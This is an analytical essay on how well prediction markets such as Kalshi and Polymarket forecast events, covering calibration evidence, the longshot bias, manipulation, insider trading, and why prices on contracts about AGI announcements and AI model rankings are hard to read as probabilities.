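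Kalshi's median forecast on the day of the meeting also matched every Federal Reserve interest rate decision, while forecasts from futures contracts on the same rate were slightly off. The difference comes from one meeting, in September 2024, when a quarter-point and a half-point cut both seemed possible. Kalshi's traders leaned towards the half-point cut, which the Fed chose.

Because Kalshi lists a contract for each of several cutoffs, Diercks and colleagues could test the whole distribution implied by prices. If that distribution is right, the actual figure should fall in its lowest tenth a tenth of the time, and likewise for every other tenth. The results came fairly close to this pattern, although low inflation and low unemployment occurred a little more often than prices implied. They suggest that prices may include a risk premium, as flood insurance does. The distortion seems to be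 small in these markets.

### The favorite-longshot bias

Buyers of cheap contracts have done much worse than buyers of expensive ones. In many betting markets, bets on unlikely outcomes (longshots) return less on average than bets on likely ones (favorites), a pattern called the favorite-longshot bias.

Bürgi, Deng and Whelan (2026), in *Makers or Takers*, looked at 46,282 Kalshi contracts from 2021 to April 2025, using prices from up to ten days before closing. Prices were informative and became more accurate as closing approached. Yet buyers of contracts costing less than 10 cents lost over 60% of their money on average, while buyers of contracts above 50 cents made a small profit. A small error in the probability implied by the price can cause a large percentage loss on a low-priced contract. A 5-cent contract that wins 3% of the time loses its buyers 40% on average, while a 95-cent contract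 that wins 98% of the time earns them only about 3%.

Bürgi and colleagues also separated makers, who post an offer and wait, from takers, who accept one. The average return was about −10% for makers and −31% for takers. The researchers explain the gap with a model in which takers hold more extreme beliefs and will pay more to be sure of a trade. To reproduce the losses on both sides, they add a slight tendency to overestimate small probabilities. The bias was clear even among the most heavily traded fifth of contracts, though it seemed to weaken in 2025.

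The evidence from Polymarket is less clear. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2026), in *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets*, analyzed 588 million trades and found that the result depended on how they averaged returns. When they pooled all the money, purchases below 10 cents (longshots) lost 19%, with a 95% confidence interval from a 47% loss to an 8% gain. When they counted each contract equally, longshots lost 6%. When they grouped related contracts into events and counted each event equally, longshots gained 4%. Longshots did worse in events with many contracts and in events that attracted the most longshot money.

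For technology contracts, which accounted for about 1% of the money spent, they found that longshots lost 21% with each contract counted equally and 19% with the money pooled. Only the 21% estimate is statistically distinguishable from zero. A 5-cent price on a technological breakthrough may therefore be too high, but this evidence is too weak to say by how much.

The bias also grows with distance. Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, measured it across Kalshi and Polymarket by fitting

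ln(q / (1 − q)) = a + b × ln(p / (1 − p))

where p is the price and q is how often the event happens at that price. If a is 0 and b is 1, prices are calibrated. If b is above 1, they are too close to 50 cents. On Kalshi, the average b rose from 0.99 in the last hour of trading to 1.32 more than a month before closing. With a at 0 and b at 1.32, a price of 10 cents corresponds to a probability of about 5%. Page and Clemen had earlier found the same pattern for distant events on the exchange InTrade, and part of the explanation is the discount for locked-up money.

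Political prices were especially compressed toward 50 cents. By Le's estimate of b for politics, a contract priced at 70 cents a week before resolution had about an 83% chance of paying out. Short-term weather prices, by contrast, were too extreme. But Le estimates that roughly half of the variation in b between groups of contracts is statistical noise, so correcting a single price this way would give a false impression of precision.

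### Whether an event will happen, and when

Timelines concern dates, and prediction markets have been much worse at predicting dates than outcomes. Fan and colleagues identified 208 unscheduled geopolitical events, such as military strikes, that were listed on Polymarket and did happen. One day before the first public report, the correct outcome was priced above 50 cents for only 56% of them. For 51 scheduled central-bank decisions, the figure was 100%.

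The US strike on Iran of February 28, 2026 is their main example. A week earlier, a contract on a strike by February 28 cost 20 cents, while contracts with deadlines of March 31 and December 31 cost 63 and 75 cents. Traders thought a strike was likely that year, but saw only about a 27% chance (0.20 / 0.75) that it would come by the end of February if it came at all that year.

Fan and colleagues read such a set of contracts as one forecast and score it by the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. The probability of a strike by February 28 is the chance of any strike that year multiplied by the chance that it comes that early, so its logarithm is a sum of two parts. Ignoring the earlier deadlines, and using logarithms to base 2,

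log(0.20) = log(0.75) + log(0.27)

−2.3 = −0.4 − 1.9

A perfect forecast would score 0. Most of the penalty here is for the date.

A comparison of prices from 282 sets of contracts with simpler forecasts found that only about an eighth of the information in the prices concerned timing. The forecast used to test timing kept the market's overall probability but spread it over the remaining days at a constant daily rate. A few large accounts profited from betting on dates, but given the current price, their trades didn't help predict whether an event would happen within days.

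These contracts mostly concerned conflicts and had deadlines within a year or so. There is little reason to expect traders to estimate a date decades away more accurately.

### Wash trading and manipulation

Trading volume can overstate how many people have considered a question, because some of it comes from wash trading, in which people trade with themselves or with partners to create the appearance of activity. Fan and colleagues used a method that traces networks of accounts and flagged 13.8% of traded shares in the markets they studied. *The Anatomy of a Decentralized Prediction Market* (2026) reports a median wash-trading share of 0.97% and a maximum of 22.2% across 600 Polymarket markets. These figures are lower bounds because its method detects only direct signs, such as the same account on both sides of a trade, and misses schemes involving several accounts.

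Double counting inflates the totals further. *Polymarket-v1 Database* (2026) excludes records from relayer addresses, which act as intermediaries, and this removes about half of all records. Polymarket's volume figure therefore depends on whether those records are counted.

Manipulators trade to move the price, and they lose money, as noise traders do, if informed traders bet against them. Diercks and colleagues cite work by Hanson and Oprea (2009) showing that markets can give reliable forecasts even when someone tries to manipulate them. In 2024 many people suspected manipulation when one trader bet heavily on Donald Trump. The trader made almost $50 million, and Marginal Revolution's *Prediction Markets for the Win* (2024) argues that he had moved prices towards accuracy. His profit suggests that he believed in the bet, but one win cannot show that the earlier price was wrong.

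A trader can also try to change the outcome. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026) studies Polymarket contracts on whether a cryptocurrency will rise or fall, some of which last only five minutes. Someone who holds many of these contracts can profit by pushing the coin's price just before the deadline. The paper finds that signs of manipulation are concentrated in bitcoin contracts, which are the most heavily traded. Heavy trading therefore doesn't protect a market from manipulation when it also increases the potential profit.

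### What people trade

Most of the money is bet on questions that have little to do with technology or public risk. Sports account for roughly 90% of Kalshi's volume, and sports, cryptocurrency prices and elections account for over 80% of Polymarket's, according to estimates from a survey in the magazine Asterisk (2026). Its author, who built Google's current internal prediction market and now runs a company that sells AI forecasts, found that only 6,797 of about 194,000 markets on the two exchanges seemed potentially useful to anyone other than the bettors.

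| Purpose | Markets | Total volume | Median volume per market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring risks, such as wars and epidemics | 2,821 | $3.8 billion | $82,000 |
| Predicting policy, such as tariffs | 1,710 | $1.42 billion | $30,000 (late 2025) |
| Interpreting news, such as the chance of a recession | 1,647 | $1.25 billion | $13,000 (late 2025) |
| Checking leaders' claims | 184 | $173 million | $44,200 |

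Most markets are thinly traded, despite the large totals. Contracts on US interest rates account for 85% of the volume in the news category. Kalshi's early contracts on COVID-19 averaged only $8,000 each. One of them asked whether weekly cases in Germany would pass 35,000 at the end of December 2021. It traded at 3% a week before the Omicron variant hit, and resolved Yes.

Asterisk also counts dozens of markets on AI, with a combined volume of about $25 million, and considers them too poor to guide a decision. Many are about which company will have the top-ranked model within a week or so.

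Markets with higher trading volume were not reliably more accurate. Asterisk found that higher volume went with greater accuracy among markets that lasted at least 90 days, about a quarter of the sample, but found no significant relationship among shorter ones. It suggests that popular topics may attract poorly informed bettors, or that a few people may account for much of the volume. A busy market can therefore pool information badly, as thin markets do.

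### Markets against other forecasters

Comparing markets fairly with other ways of pooling judgment requires forecasts on the same questions at the same time. Asterisk found too little overlap to compare Kalshi and Polymarket with Manifold or Metaculus, and concluded that the large exchanges have not been shown to be more accurate.

Statistical pooling can correct some of the same faults that appear in market prices. Baron and colleagues (2014), whom Le cites, showed that moving underconfident forecasts further from 50% can improve them. This helps when forecasters have independent evidence, as the two people at 70% did. A site that collects probabilities can make this adjustment afterward, using its past results to decide how far to move the forecasts.

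AI systems are newer competitors. The Asterisk author's company entered AI forecasters in a play-money market in January 2024 and reports that they beat most human traders. The models it used are now badly out of date. In October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute projected that AI would match the best human forecasters around late 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028. If AI forecasters become cheap enough, they could also trade, which would lower the cost of research in markets that people now ignore.

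Some smaller markets cover subjects closer to technology than elections are. Google, Microsoft and the CIA have all run internal markets, with mixed success according to Asterisk. Economists including Cowgill and Zitzewitz have studied company markets, and Dreber and colleagues have studied markets on whether scientific results replicate. In both settings, organizers can ask many similar questions that resolve within months, so they can check the markets' calibration in the field they care about.

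### One-off events

For a single event, even a large disagreement between forecasters is almost impossible to settle. Just before the 2024 US presidential election, the real-money markets gave Trump about a 60% chance, while Metaculus, Manifold and the forecaster Nate Silver were at about 50%. Trump won, and many people concluded that the markets had known better. Astral Codex Ten's *Congrats To Polymarket, But I Still Think They Were Mispriced* argues that the result should hardly change anyone's mind. Its author had been 90% confident that Metaculus was right, which is odds of 9 to 1. A Trump win was only slightly less likely under Metaculus's forecast, so the new odds are

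9 × (0.5 / 0.6) = 7.5

or about 88%. The same arithmetic applies to Saiegh, in *Forecasting the 2024 U.S. Presidential Election*, who finds that stock options predicted the result better than either polls or prediction markets.

Repeated events would eventually settle the matter, but slowly. If 60% is the right figure each time, one result shifts the logarithm of the odds towards it by an average of

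0.6 × ln(0.6 / 0.5) + 0.4 × ln(0.4 / 0.5) = 0.02

Moving from odds of 9 to 1 against the markets to 9 to 1 in their favor takes about 220 independent elections, because the log odds must shift by a total of ln(81), or about 4.4.

The arrival of AGI would be a one-time event, so nobody can measure the calibration of a market on it. Researchers can only extrapolate from other contracts. The tendency to overprice longshots, especially on events far in the future, probably carries over, because it comes from how people trade and has appeared on several exchanges and many topics. Markets' difficulty predicting dates probably applies too, since AGI, like a military strike and unlike a central-bank meeting, has no scheduled date.

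The good results on inflation and interest rates are much harder to generalize to transformative AI. Traders in those markets had new data every month, professional forecasts to compare with and a long series of past outcomes to learn from. Weekly contracts on the best AI model also build up a record, but only of predicting small changes in a ranking. A trader could be excellent at predicting those changes without having any idea when AI will transform the economy.

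## What contracts on AI milestones measure

Kalshi and Polymarket both list contracts that pay if a company announces that it has achieved AGI, even if the claim is false. Their prices therefore reflect what traders expect companies to say as well as what they expect AI to be able to do.

### Paying on an announcement

Kalshi's broadest AGI contract pays if any public or private company "officially announces that it has achieved Artificial General Intelligence" after the listing date and before the deadline. The rules appear in *When will any company achieve AGI?*, a page from Solflare, a cryptocurrency wallet that offers Kalshi's contracts. The company must say explicitly that it has achieved, attained, reached or developed AGI, so calling a system "AGI-level" or "near-AGI" is not enough.

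The rules define what counts as a company but not what counts as AGI. A private firm qualifies if its existence is verifiable and at least two news outlets on Kalshi's list have covered its finances or profile. A start-up with a little press coverage could therefore settle the contract by announcing AGI in a press release.

Kalshi's separate contract on OpenAI pays if OpenAI announces that it has attained AGI. This one-sentence rule also appears in Solflare's *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?*, and OpenAI is the only source for verifying the announcement. Polymarket's version, listed in Struct's *openai announces it has achieved agi before 2027*, pays if the company or an official representative "announces that it has created an artificial general intelligence" by the end of 2026. Polymarket relies mainly on official statements but also accepts a consensus of credible reporting.

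Let a be the probability that a company achieves AGI by the deadline, t the probability of an announcement if one does, and f the probability of an announcement if none does. Leaving aside fees and risk,

price = a × t + (1 − a) × f

A price of 64 cents is consistent with different probabilities of AGI, depending on how reliably companies announce it. If they would always announce AGI and never claim it falsely, the probability of AGI is 64%. If they would always announce it but there is also a 50% chance of a false claim when AGI hasn't been achieved, the probability is 28%. If the chance that they would announce real AGI is 80% and the chance of a false claim is still 50%, the probability is about 47%.

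Both t and f depend on things other than capability. A start-up looking for investors may gain from claiming AGI early. A company with public shareholders risks a lawsuit if it misleads them, so its lawyers may prefer a phrase like "AGI-level", which doesn't count. Commercial contracts matter too. OpenAI's original partnership with Microsoft excluded AGI from the technology that Microsoft could license, so declaring AGI would have had large financial consequences. The two companies ended their AGI agreement in 2026, according to Value the Markets' *Impact of the AGI Agreement Termination on Microsoft and OpenAI*. Ending an agreement like that can change the chance of an announcement even if OpenAI's models stay the same.

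An executive can even settle a contract as a joke. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*, a January 2026 column on prediction markets, describes how Brian Armstrong, the head of the crypto exchange Coinbase, ended an earnings call by reading out a list of words, including "Web3", because people had bet on whether he would say them. The market was worth about $50,000, and he later called the stunt trolling. A contract on whether a company claims to have built AGI would also depend on a few spoken or written words, although a false claim would harm the company far more than saying "Web3" would.

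Disputes over wording are also likely, because people disagree about what counts as AGI. Even the word "suit," whose meaning is much less contested, has caused a dispute. Polymarket traders bet over $100 million on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, would wear a suit, and he wore jackets that some news organizations called suits and others did not. Polymarket decides such disputes by a vote among holders of a cryptocurrency called UMA, and the voters switched sides several times before settling on No.

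At Kalshi, a member of staff decides the outcome, and staff can be very literal. In a market on the audience for the 2025 Oscars, Kalshi used the first figure that the New York Times published, although the newspaper published a higher one the next day. By the same logic, a contract on a company announcing AGI might still pay out if the company withdrew the announcement after a day. According to PYMNTS's *Kalshi Creates AI Agent to Smooth Prediction Market Contracts*, Kalshi has built an AI agent to deal with problems in the wording of its contracts. Better wording could clarify what counts as an announcement, but traders would still be betting on an announcement rather than on AGI itself.

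### Turning a ladder of prices into a timeline

Kalshi lists the any-company contract with several deadlines. The before-2030 contract pays whenever the before-2029 contract pays, and also if the first announcement comes during 2029. The difference between their prices is therefore the implied probability that the first announcement comes in 2029.

PredictMarketCap's *Will any company announce that it has achieved Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)* gives Kalshi's prices for March 28, 2026. Subtracting each price from the next gives this timeline:

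| Deadline | Price | Period of first announcement | Implied probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before April 2028 | 51% | Up to March 2028 | 51% |
| Before July 2028 | 48% | April to June 2028 | −3% |
| Before 2029 | 56% | July to December 2028 | 8% |
| Before 2030 | 57% | 2029 | 1% |
| Before 2031 | 62% | 2030 | 5% |
| None | | 2031 or later, or never | 38% |

A negative probability is impossible, so at least one of the first two prices was wrong. In principle, a trader could have profited by buying Yes on the July 2028 contract for 48 cents and No on the April 2028 contract for 49. The pair costs 97 cents and pays at least a dollar. But the trader might have to wait two years for a gain of 3 cents, which is about 1.5% a year before fees. The trader also may not have been able to buy at the displayed prices, since they can be midpoints or old trades.

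Subtracting one price from another makes this problem worse because the difference contains the errors in both. Suppose buyers were offering 2 cents less than each displayed price and sellers were asking 2 cents more. The 2029 contract would then be worth between 54 and 58 cents, and the 2030 contract between 55 and 59. The implied chance of a first announcement during 2029 could be anything from −3% to 5%, so the 1% in the table means almost nothing. The 51% chance of an announcement by the end of March 2028 is much less sensitive to the spread because it comes from a single price.

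A later set of prices confirms that the small differences are unstable. Around June 2026, Solflare showed 64% for an announcement before 2029, 71% before 2030 and 73% before 2031. That implies a 7% chance of an announcement during 2029 and 2% during 2030. The March prices had made 2030 look five times as likely as 2029, but the June prices made it look less than a third as likely. It is hard to think of any AI news from those months that would justify the change.

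The June ladder also implies an oddly steep drop in the chance of an announcement from one year to the next. If no company announces AGI before 2029, the chance of an announcement in 2029 is 7/36, or about 19%. If none does so before 2030, the chance in 2030 is only 2/29, or about 7%. Some decline is reasonable, because several years without a claim would suggest that AGI is hard to build or that companies are reluctant to announce it. But a drop this steep more likely comes from thin trading, or from the discount buyers demand when their money is locked up for years.

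Kalshi's ladder for OpenAI looks more sensible. In about April 2026 the prices were 15% for an announcement before 2027, 26% before 2028 and 44% before 2030. These prices imply an 11% chance of an announcement in 2027, 18% in 2028 or 2029, and 56% later or never. If there has been no earlier announcement, the chance in each year from 2027 to 2029 is about 13%. Traders who have no idea which year is most likely would probably also produce a constant rate.

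### How much money is behind the AGI prices

Very few people trade some of these contracts. In about mid-June 2026, Struct showed that 504 traders had used Polymarket's OpenAI contract, with a total volume of $78,000. The contract's 25 latest entries covered about six days and added up to roughly $276, even counting both sides of each trade. Several trades were for less than two dollars. On the same day, a market on whether Anthropic would have the best AI model at the end of June had a volume of $1.82 million.

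Those small trades valued Yes at between 11.5 and 13.5 cents. Prices had been much the same in late 2025, when The Information's *When Will We Reach AGI* reported that prices on Kalshi and Polymarket implied an 11% to 15% chance of OpenAI announcing AGI in 2026. But the price of a contract with a fixed deadline should normally fall as time passes and nothing happens. If an announcement were equally likely at any time in the year, a 13% chance would have fallen to about 7% by mid-June. Traders may have become more optimistic about the second half of the year, or nobody may have found it worthwhile to push the price down for a few hundred dollars.

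### Contracts that settle soon

Model releases are easier to verify than AGI. Under Kalshi's *MODELRELEASE* terms, a contract pays if a named company releases a named model to the public by the deadline. A closed beta doesn't count, but a release to only some paying customers does. These contracts attract much more money than contracts on AGI. Traders bet nearly $10 million on the release of one OpenAI model in late 2025, according to The Information.

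The contracts also settle quickly. Before OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on April 23, 2026, Polymarket's contract on a release by June 30 traded at about 95%. *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.5* (Miller, 2026) reports that this contract and those with deadlines of April 23 and April 30 rose to 100% on the launch, and that traders exchanged about $342,000 in 24 hours.

Markets on AI model releases meet several of the conditions for pooling information well. Many people may hold a small clue, such as a leaked name or an employee's remark, and can profit from it within weeks. Similar contracts appear often. But the outcome depends on a company's decision. A laboratory might finish a powerful model and keep it for internal use, or give an expected name to a modest upgrade. The release date shows when customers can use a product with that name, which may be long after researchers first had the capability.

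Contracts on rankings are closer to a measure of capability. Kalshi has listed contracts on Arena, a website formerly called LMSYS Chatbot Arena, where people compare anonymous answers from two AI models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into chess-style ratings. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly Chinese report on the rankings, warns that they reflect users' preferences and aren't an absolute test of ability.

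On this scale, a lead of d points means that voters should prefer the higher-rated model with a probability of

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A contract on who comes first pays the same whatever the size of the lead, and the lead can be small. On November 23, 2026, IT之家 listed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first with 1,527 points and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 seventh with 1,503. A gap of 24 points implies that voters would prefer the Google model about 53% of the time. Meta, the nearest rival laboratory, was 16 points behind Google, which corresponds to about 52%.

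Ties can also affect whether a contract pays. Under the terms in Kalshi's *TOPAI*, a contract pays if a company has the top-ranked model at 10 a.m. Eastern time on any day before the deadline, but a tied model does not count. A week before Carbon reached 1,527 points, it led Gemini 4 Argon, another Google model, by only four points. 金融界's *AI大模型周榜* (2026) reported the two as joint first because the gap was within the margin of error. If Kalshi's terms are read literally, a contract on Google would not have paid out that day, although Google held both top places.

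Under those terms, a company needs to lead on only one morning, so contracts on several companies can all pay, and their prices can add up to more than a dollar. Another set of Kalshi contracts covers which company's model will lead the coding section of LiveBench, a set of regularly rewritten test questions, on the morning of December 31, 2026. 商傳媒's *AI編碼模型王座爭奪戰 Kalshi與專家對冠軍看法分歧* (2026) explains that all nine listed contracts become worthless if an unlisted company wins. These prices should therefore add up to less than a dollar, and anyone who rescales them to 100% will overstate every listed company's chances.

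In late August the bid for Anthropic on that contract was close to 60 cents. A panel of eight people described as experts gave median probabilities of 35.0% for Anthropic, 36.7% for OpenAI and 9.5% for unlisted companies. Anthropic led by about two points at the time, but the panel thought a new OpenAI coding model could change that before the end of the year. Traders may have given too much weight to the current ranking, or the panel may have given it too little, and one result in December will be only weak evidence about which is true.

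Prices in "best AI model" markets respond to current rankings and new releases, so they can change greatly within months. Polymarket prices implied an 85% chance that Anthropic would have the best model at the end of June 2026. By October 13, the chances for the end of that month were 70% for Google, 23% for Anthropic and below 1% for OpenAI, as 吳 (2026) reported in *AI模型競賽白熱化 谷歌十月稱霸預測市場*. Meta's chance rose from about 1.5% to 3.5% after it released its Muse Wonder models.

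### Influencing the ranking

A company can improve its Arena position without making its model better at difficult work. Since voters choose the answer they prefer, it can train a model to write in a style they like. It can also enter several models. Google's models held the top three places on November 23. Every rating contains some random error, so a company with more entries has a better chance of getting at least one rating that is a few points too high. The release date also matters, because a new model needs a certain number of votes before it appears in the ranking.

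Traders could try to influence the votes. The names of the models are hidden, but a voter who recognized a model's style could favor it, and when the lead is only a few points, a small bias could change the result. The people who run a data source have even more power over the outcome. Astral Codex Ten describes a Polymarket contract on whether Russia would capture the Ukrainian town of Myrnohrad. The contract relied on maps from the Institute for the Study of War, a research group. A few hours before the contract settled, the map falsely showed the town as captured. Polymarket paid out on Yes, and the institute later called the edit unapproved and fired a staff member. Kalshi's any-company AGI contract bars employees of its sources from trading, which reduces this risk but depends on catching those who trade anyway.

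### Trading by laboratory staff

Employees of an AI company may know a model's release date weeks before anyone else. Kalshi's any-company AGI contract bars anyone with material non-public information from trading. The Information reported in late 2025 that AI companies had also been trying to stop staff from using confidential information in prediction markets.

The best-known suspected insider in the industry is a Polymarket trader called AlphaRaccoon, who made $1 million by correctly answering 22 of 23 questions about Google's most popular searches of the year. Astral Codex Ten concludes that the trader must work at Google, though nobody has publicly identified them. Suspicious bets don't always come from insiders. Twelve hours before the 2025 Nobel Peace Prize announcement, a large bet raised the winner's price from 4% to 73%. An interview with a person said to be the trader suggested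 that they had found a draft of the announcement on the Nobel website.

This kind of trading is useful to someone who only reads the price. Astral Codex Ten argues that insider trading hurts other traders but should make prices more accurate. Anyone who checked the Nobel market that night learned the likely winner half a day early, whether the information came from an insider or a clever search.

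That accuracy costs the other traders money, and they may leave. Suppose an event has a 50% chance, and one in ten people who accept a market maker's offers already knows the outcome. The rest buy Yes or No at random. If the event is going to happen, 55% of customers will buy Yes, and if it isn't, only 45% will. After someone buys Yes, the maker should put the chance at 55%, so to break even it has to sell Yes at 55 cents and, by the same reasoning, buy it at 45. If three in ten customers are insiders, those prices become 65 and 35. Ordinary traders then have good reason to stay away because of the 30-cent gap, and without them insiders have nobody to profit from.

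An insider may also be able to change the outcome. An employee with some influence over a launch could bet on a delay and then cause one. The price would be accurate, but the bet would have led to a later launch for everyone else. Kalshi's position accountability level of $25,000 per member for each release contract reduces this incentive but doesn't remove it. Exchanges typically ask traders who exceed such a level for more information.

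Insiders are probably less important in the AGI markets because there is so little money to win. The economist Alan Cole similarly doubted that the White House press secretary would risk her job over a bet on the length of a briefing, which could have earned her only about $4,000. Polymarket's OpenAI contract had liquidity of only $9,139 in June 2026, so an employee who knew of a coming AGI announcement couldn't have made much from it. Insiders would also know most about the company's plan for the announcement, so their trades would make the price a better forecast of the announcement but not necessarily of AGI.

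### Comparing the prices with other forecasts

Kalshi's March 2026 prices implied a median date of early 2028 for an AGI announcement. In late 2025, traders on the play-money site Manifold put the median date for AGI's arrival in 2036. Around the same time, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever predicted that an AI able to learn as well as a person was 5 to 20 years away, or roughly 2030 to 2045.

These forecasts are less contradictory than they look. Someone who gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving before 2029 could still pay 64 cents for Kalshi's contract if they see a 55% chance that a company will announce it prematurely. Part of the gap may also come from the months between the forecasts or from the different people on each site. Without a separate estimate of the probability of a false or premature claim, we can't tell how much of the gap comes from real disagreement about the technology.

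Forecasts of who will be first show the same problem. In spring 2026, Kalshi's prices were 57% for any company announcing AGI before 2030 and about 44% for OpenAI doing so. An announcement by OpenAI would normally settle both contracts, so the prices implied about a 13% chance that only other companies would announce it. Yet in late 2025, Google DeepMind was the favorite to develop AGI first in two Manifold markets, according to The Information. A person could consistently believe that Google is more likely to build AGI first and that OpenAI is more likely to announce that it has built it.

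Some contracts depend on a test, so companies can't settle them with a press release. In 2024 Kalshi notified the US derivatives regulator of a contract on whether the inventor Ray Kurzweil would be right in his prediction that an AI will pass the Turing test, in which judges try to tell a machine from a person by conversation, by 2029. Kalshi has also drawn up terms for contracts on whether a model will reach a given Arena rating, which can cover any model or only those from a particular company or country. But an Arena rating measures how often people prefer a model to its rivals, and a Turing test measures how well it imitates a person in conversation.

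## Distant dates and outcomes in which money is worthless

Even if a contract defined AGI perfectly, its price could be far from the probability of AGI. The payout might be ten years away, and a dollar might buy much less happiness in a world with AGI, or none if everyone is dead. Contracts on elections and inflation mostly avoid both problems.

### The cost of waiting

A trader who buys an event contract normally pays the full price at once. Suppose a contract settles in ten years, the exchange pays no interest, safe assets earn 4% a year, and a trader thinks the event has a 60% chance of happening. A dollar invested safely grows to $1.48 in ten years, so a dollar due then is worth about 67.6 cents today. She should pay at most 60% of that, or 40.5 cents, for Yes and at most 40% of it, or 27 cents, for No. Buying No for 27 cents is the same as selling Yes for 73, so she won't trade when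 the price of Yes is between 40.5 and 73 cents.

Even someone certain that the event won't happen should pay at most 67.6 cents for No. A new pair of Yes and No shares costs a dollar, so she has no reason to bet against the event when Yes costs less than 32.4 cents. Traders who expect other people to change their minds within months can partly avoid this problem by selling early instead of waiting ten years, but they are then betting on those people's opinions as well as on the event.

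Over one year the effect is only a few cents, but that is large relative to the probability of an unlikely event. If an event has a 1% chance, a No share pays 99 cents on average a year from now, which is worth 95.2 cents today. When the Yes price is 4.8 cents, a No share costs 95.2 cents, so nobody who agrees with the 1% estimate can profit by pushing the Yes price down, and it can stay at nearly five times the probability.

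*When Certainty Is Not Worth It* describes a Polymarket contract on whether Jesus Christ would return in 2025. Shares of No traded at around 96 cents for months. Anyone who bought them earned about 4.2% for locking up their money for most of the year, so the price of Yes doesn't show that traders saw a 4% chance of the Second Coming.

The same paper used persistently high-priced Polymarket contracts to estimate the return that traders wanted on locked-up money. This return averaged between 3.1% and 6.9% a year, depending on the method. Near-certain contracts look more underpriced the further they are from settlement, and correcting for this return removed 48% to 88% of that pattern. But the correction can't raise both the Yes and No prices, because together they cost a dollar. It is therefore most useful near 0 or 100 cents, where one side ties up nearly all the money.

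### Evidence from distant contracts

Page and Clemen (2013), in *Do Prediction Markets Produce Well-Calibrated Probability Forecasts?*, added the cost of waiting to Manski's model of traders who care only about average winnings. Let b be the number of dollars at settlement that a trader values as much as one dollar today. At a price of p, a trader who puts the chance at q buys Yes if

q > p × b

and buys No if

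q < 1 − (1 − p) × b

If b is 1.1 and the price is 80 cents, people buy Yes only if they put the chance above 88%, and No only if they put it below 78%. Anyone in between stays out. The gap is wider above the price because Yes costs more than No and ties up more money. For most plausible distributions of beliefs, more Yes buyers than No buyers drop out, and the price falls towards 50 cents. Cheap contracts rise towards 50 cents for the same reason.

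Page and Clemen compared prices with outcomes using 512,612 trades in 1,787 markets on the exchange Intrade. Events priced at 20 cents happened 15.3% of the time, and events priced at 80 cents happened 87.4% of the time. In political markets the figures were 10.9% and 92.8%. Prices were therefore biased toward 50 cents. The bias was larger when more than 100 days remained, and higher trading volume did not significantly reduce it. They concluded that a market on an event a year or more away will either fail to produce a price or produce a biased one.

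Waiting may not be the whole explanation, since traders may also have less information about distant events, as Page and Clemen acknowledge. Their model also predicts no trading at very high and very low prices, but people did trade at those prices, perhaps because they enjoyed gambling or wanted to influence the price. No market in the sample lasted longer than 649 days, so the results may not apply to a contract on AGI by 2040. Maresca (2026), in *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?*, extrapolated their fitted curve to two years and got errors of more than 30 percentage points for events with a true chance of 5% or 95%, which he considers implausible.

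Impatience could explain why nobody traded the bias away. Page and Clemen tested a simple strategy on the later half of their data, buying every contract priced above 50 cents and selling every contract priced below. It returned 9.55% on average, but that gain would have disappeared for a trader with a discount rate of 25%.

### Interest on open positions

An exchange can compensate traders for waiting by paying interest on the money they have at stake. Kalshi's *Great deal. Bad graphic design* announced a rate of 4.05% on cash and open positions from October 10, 2024. On December 4, 2026, Kalshi was paying 3.50% a year to US users with an average monthly balance of at least $250. In March 2026, Polymarket paid 4% on only 13 listed events. These concerned elections, political leaders and a ceasefire in Ukraine, and none concerned AI.

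With interest at Kalshi's rate, the trader with the 60% estimate would pay up to 56.6 cents for Yes and 37.7 cents for No, if both the rate and the price stayed constant for ten years. The range of prices at which she won't trade would shrink from about 32 cents to about 6.

But Kalshi can change the rate at any time, and it pays interest on the current value of a position. In Maresca's example, a trader buys 1,000 contracts at 50 cents and the price falls to 25 cents. The trader then earns interest on $250, although she paid $500. A trader who buys Yes on AGI and holds it through years of falling prices would earn less and less interest.

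Maresca tested interest payments in simulated markets of ten AI agents. Every agent received a noisy clue about the true probability, which was either 5% or 95%, and could also invest in a safe or a risky asset. Moving settlement from four days away to two years away cut the share of their wealth that agents held in the prediction market from 75% to 17%. Paying interest raised the share to 62% and removed about 83% of the loss of accuracy. The longer wait had added only 0.72 percentage points to the bias, compared with about 6 in the theoretical model he used for comparison. The agents may have been unusually willing to bet, because Maresca excluded those with low risk tolerance after they rarely took part in pilot runs.

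The evidence from people is less encouraging. Intrade paid bank interest on balances above $20,000, but the bias persisted. Page and Clemen suggest that skilled traders give up much more than bank interest when their money is tied up, because someone who makes 2% on each trade earns over 10% in five trades. A person who expects AGI soon might also prefer to own shares in AI companies, and interest of 3.5% may not be enough to persuade them to sell.

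Polymarket can also release some of the money early when only one of several outcomes can happen. Suppose a set of contracts covers the year in which AGI arrives, and a trader holds one No share each for 2027, 2028 and 2029. At most one of these shares can lose, so she is sure to receive at least two dollars. In some such markets, Polymarket would let her exchange the three shares for two dollars immediately, plus a Yes share in each remaining outcome. This reduces the cost of waiting, but it doesn't work for a single yes-or-no contract.

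### When winnings are worth less

Interest does not help if money loses its value. In the two-outcome price formula, m1 is the value of an extra dollar if the event happens and m0 is its value if it doesn't. Suppose AGI has a 50% chance, and half of the worlds with AGI end in human extinction before anyone can spend their winnings. If a dollar keeps its usual value in the other half, m1 is 0.5 on average, and

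price = (0.5 × 0.5) / (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.33

Suppose traders put the chance of AGI at 50%, and a contract pays $1 if AGI arrives. If they expect AGI to cause extinction half the time, the contract trades at 0.25 / 0.75, or 33 cents. If they instead expect AGI to kill nobody but make people so rich that an extra dollar is worth a tenth as much to them, the price is 0.05 / 0.55, or 9 cents. If they expect extinction half the time and a dollar to be worth a tenth as much otherwise, the price is about 5 cents.

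The 33-cent price is also the probability of AGI among worlds in which people survive. Out of 100 possible worlds, 25 have AGI and survivors, 50 have no AGI, and 25 have no survivors to collect a payout. The price is accurate for the first 75 but excludes the 25 that matter most to someone worried about AI.

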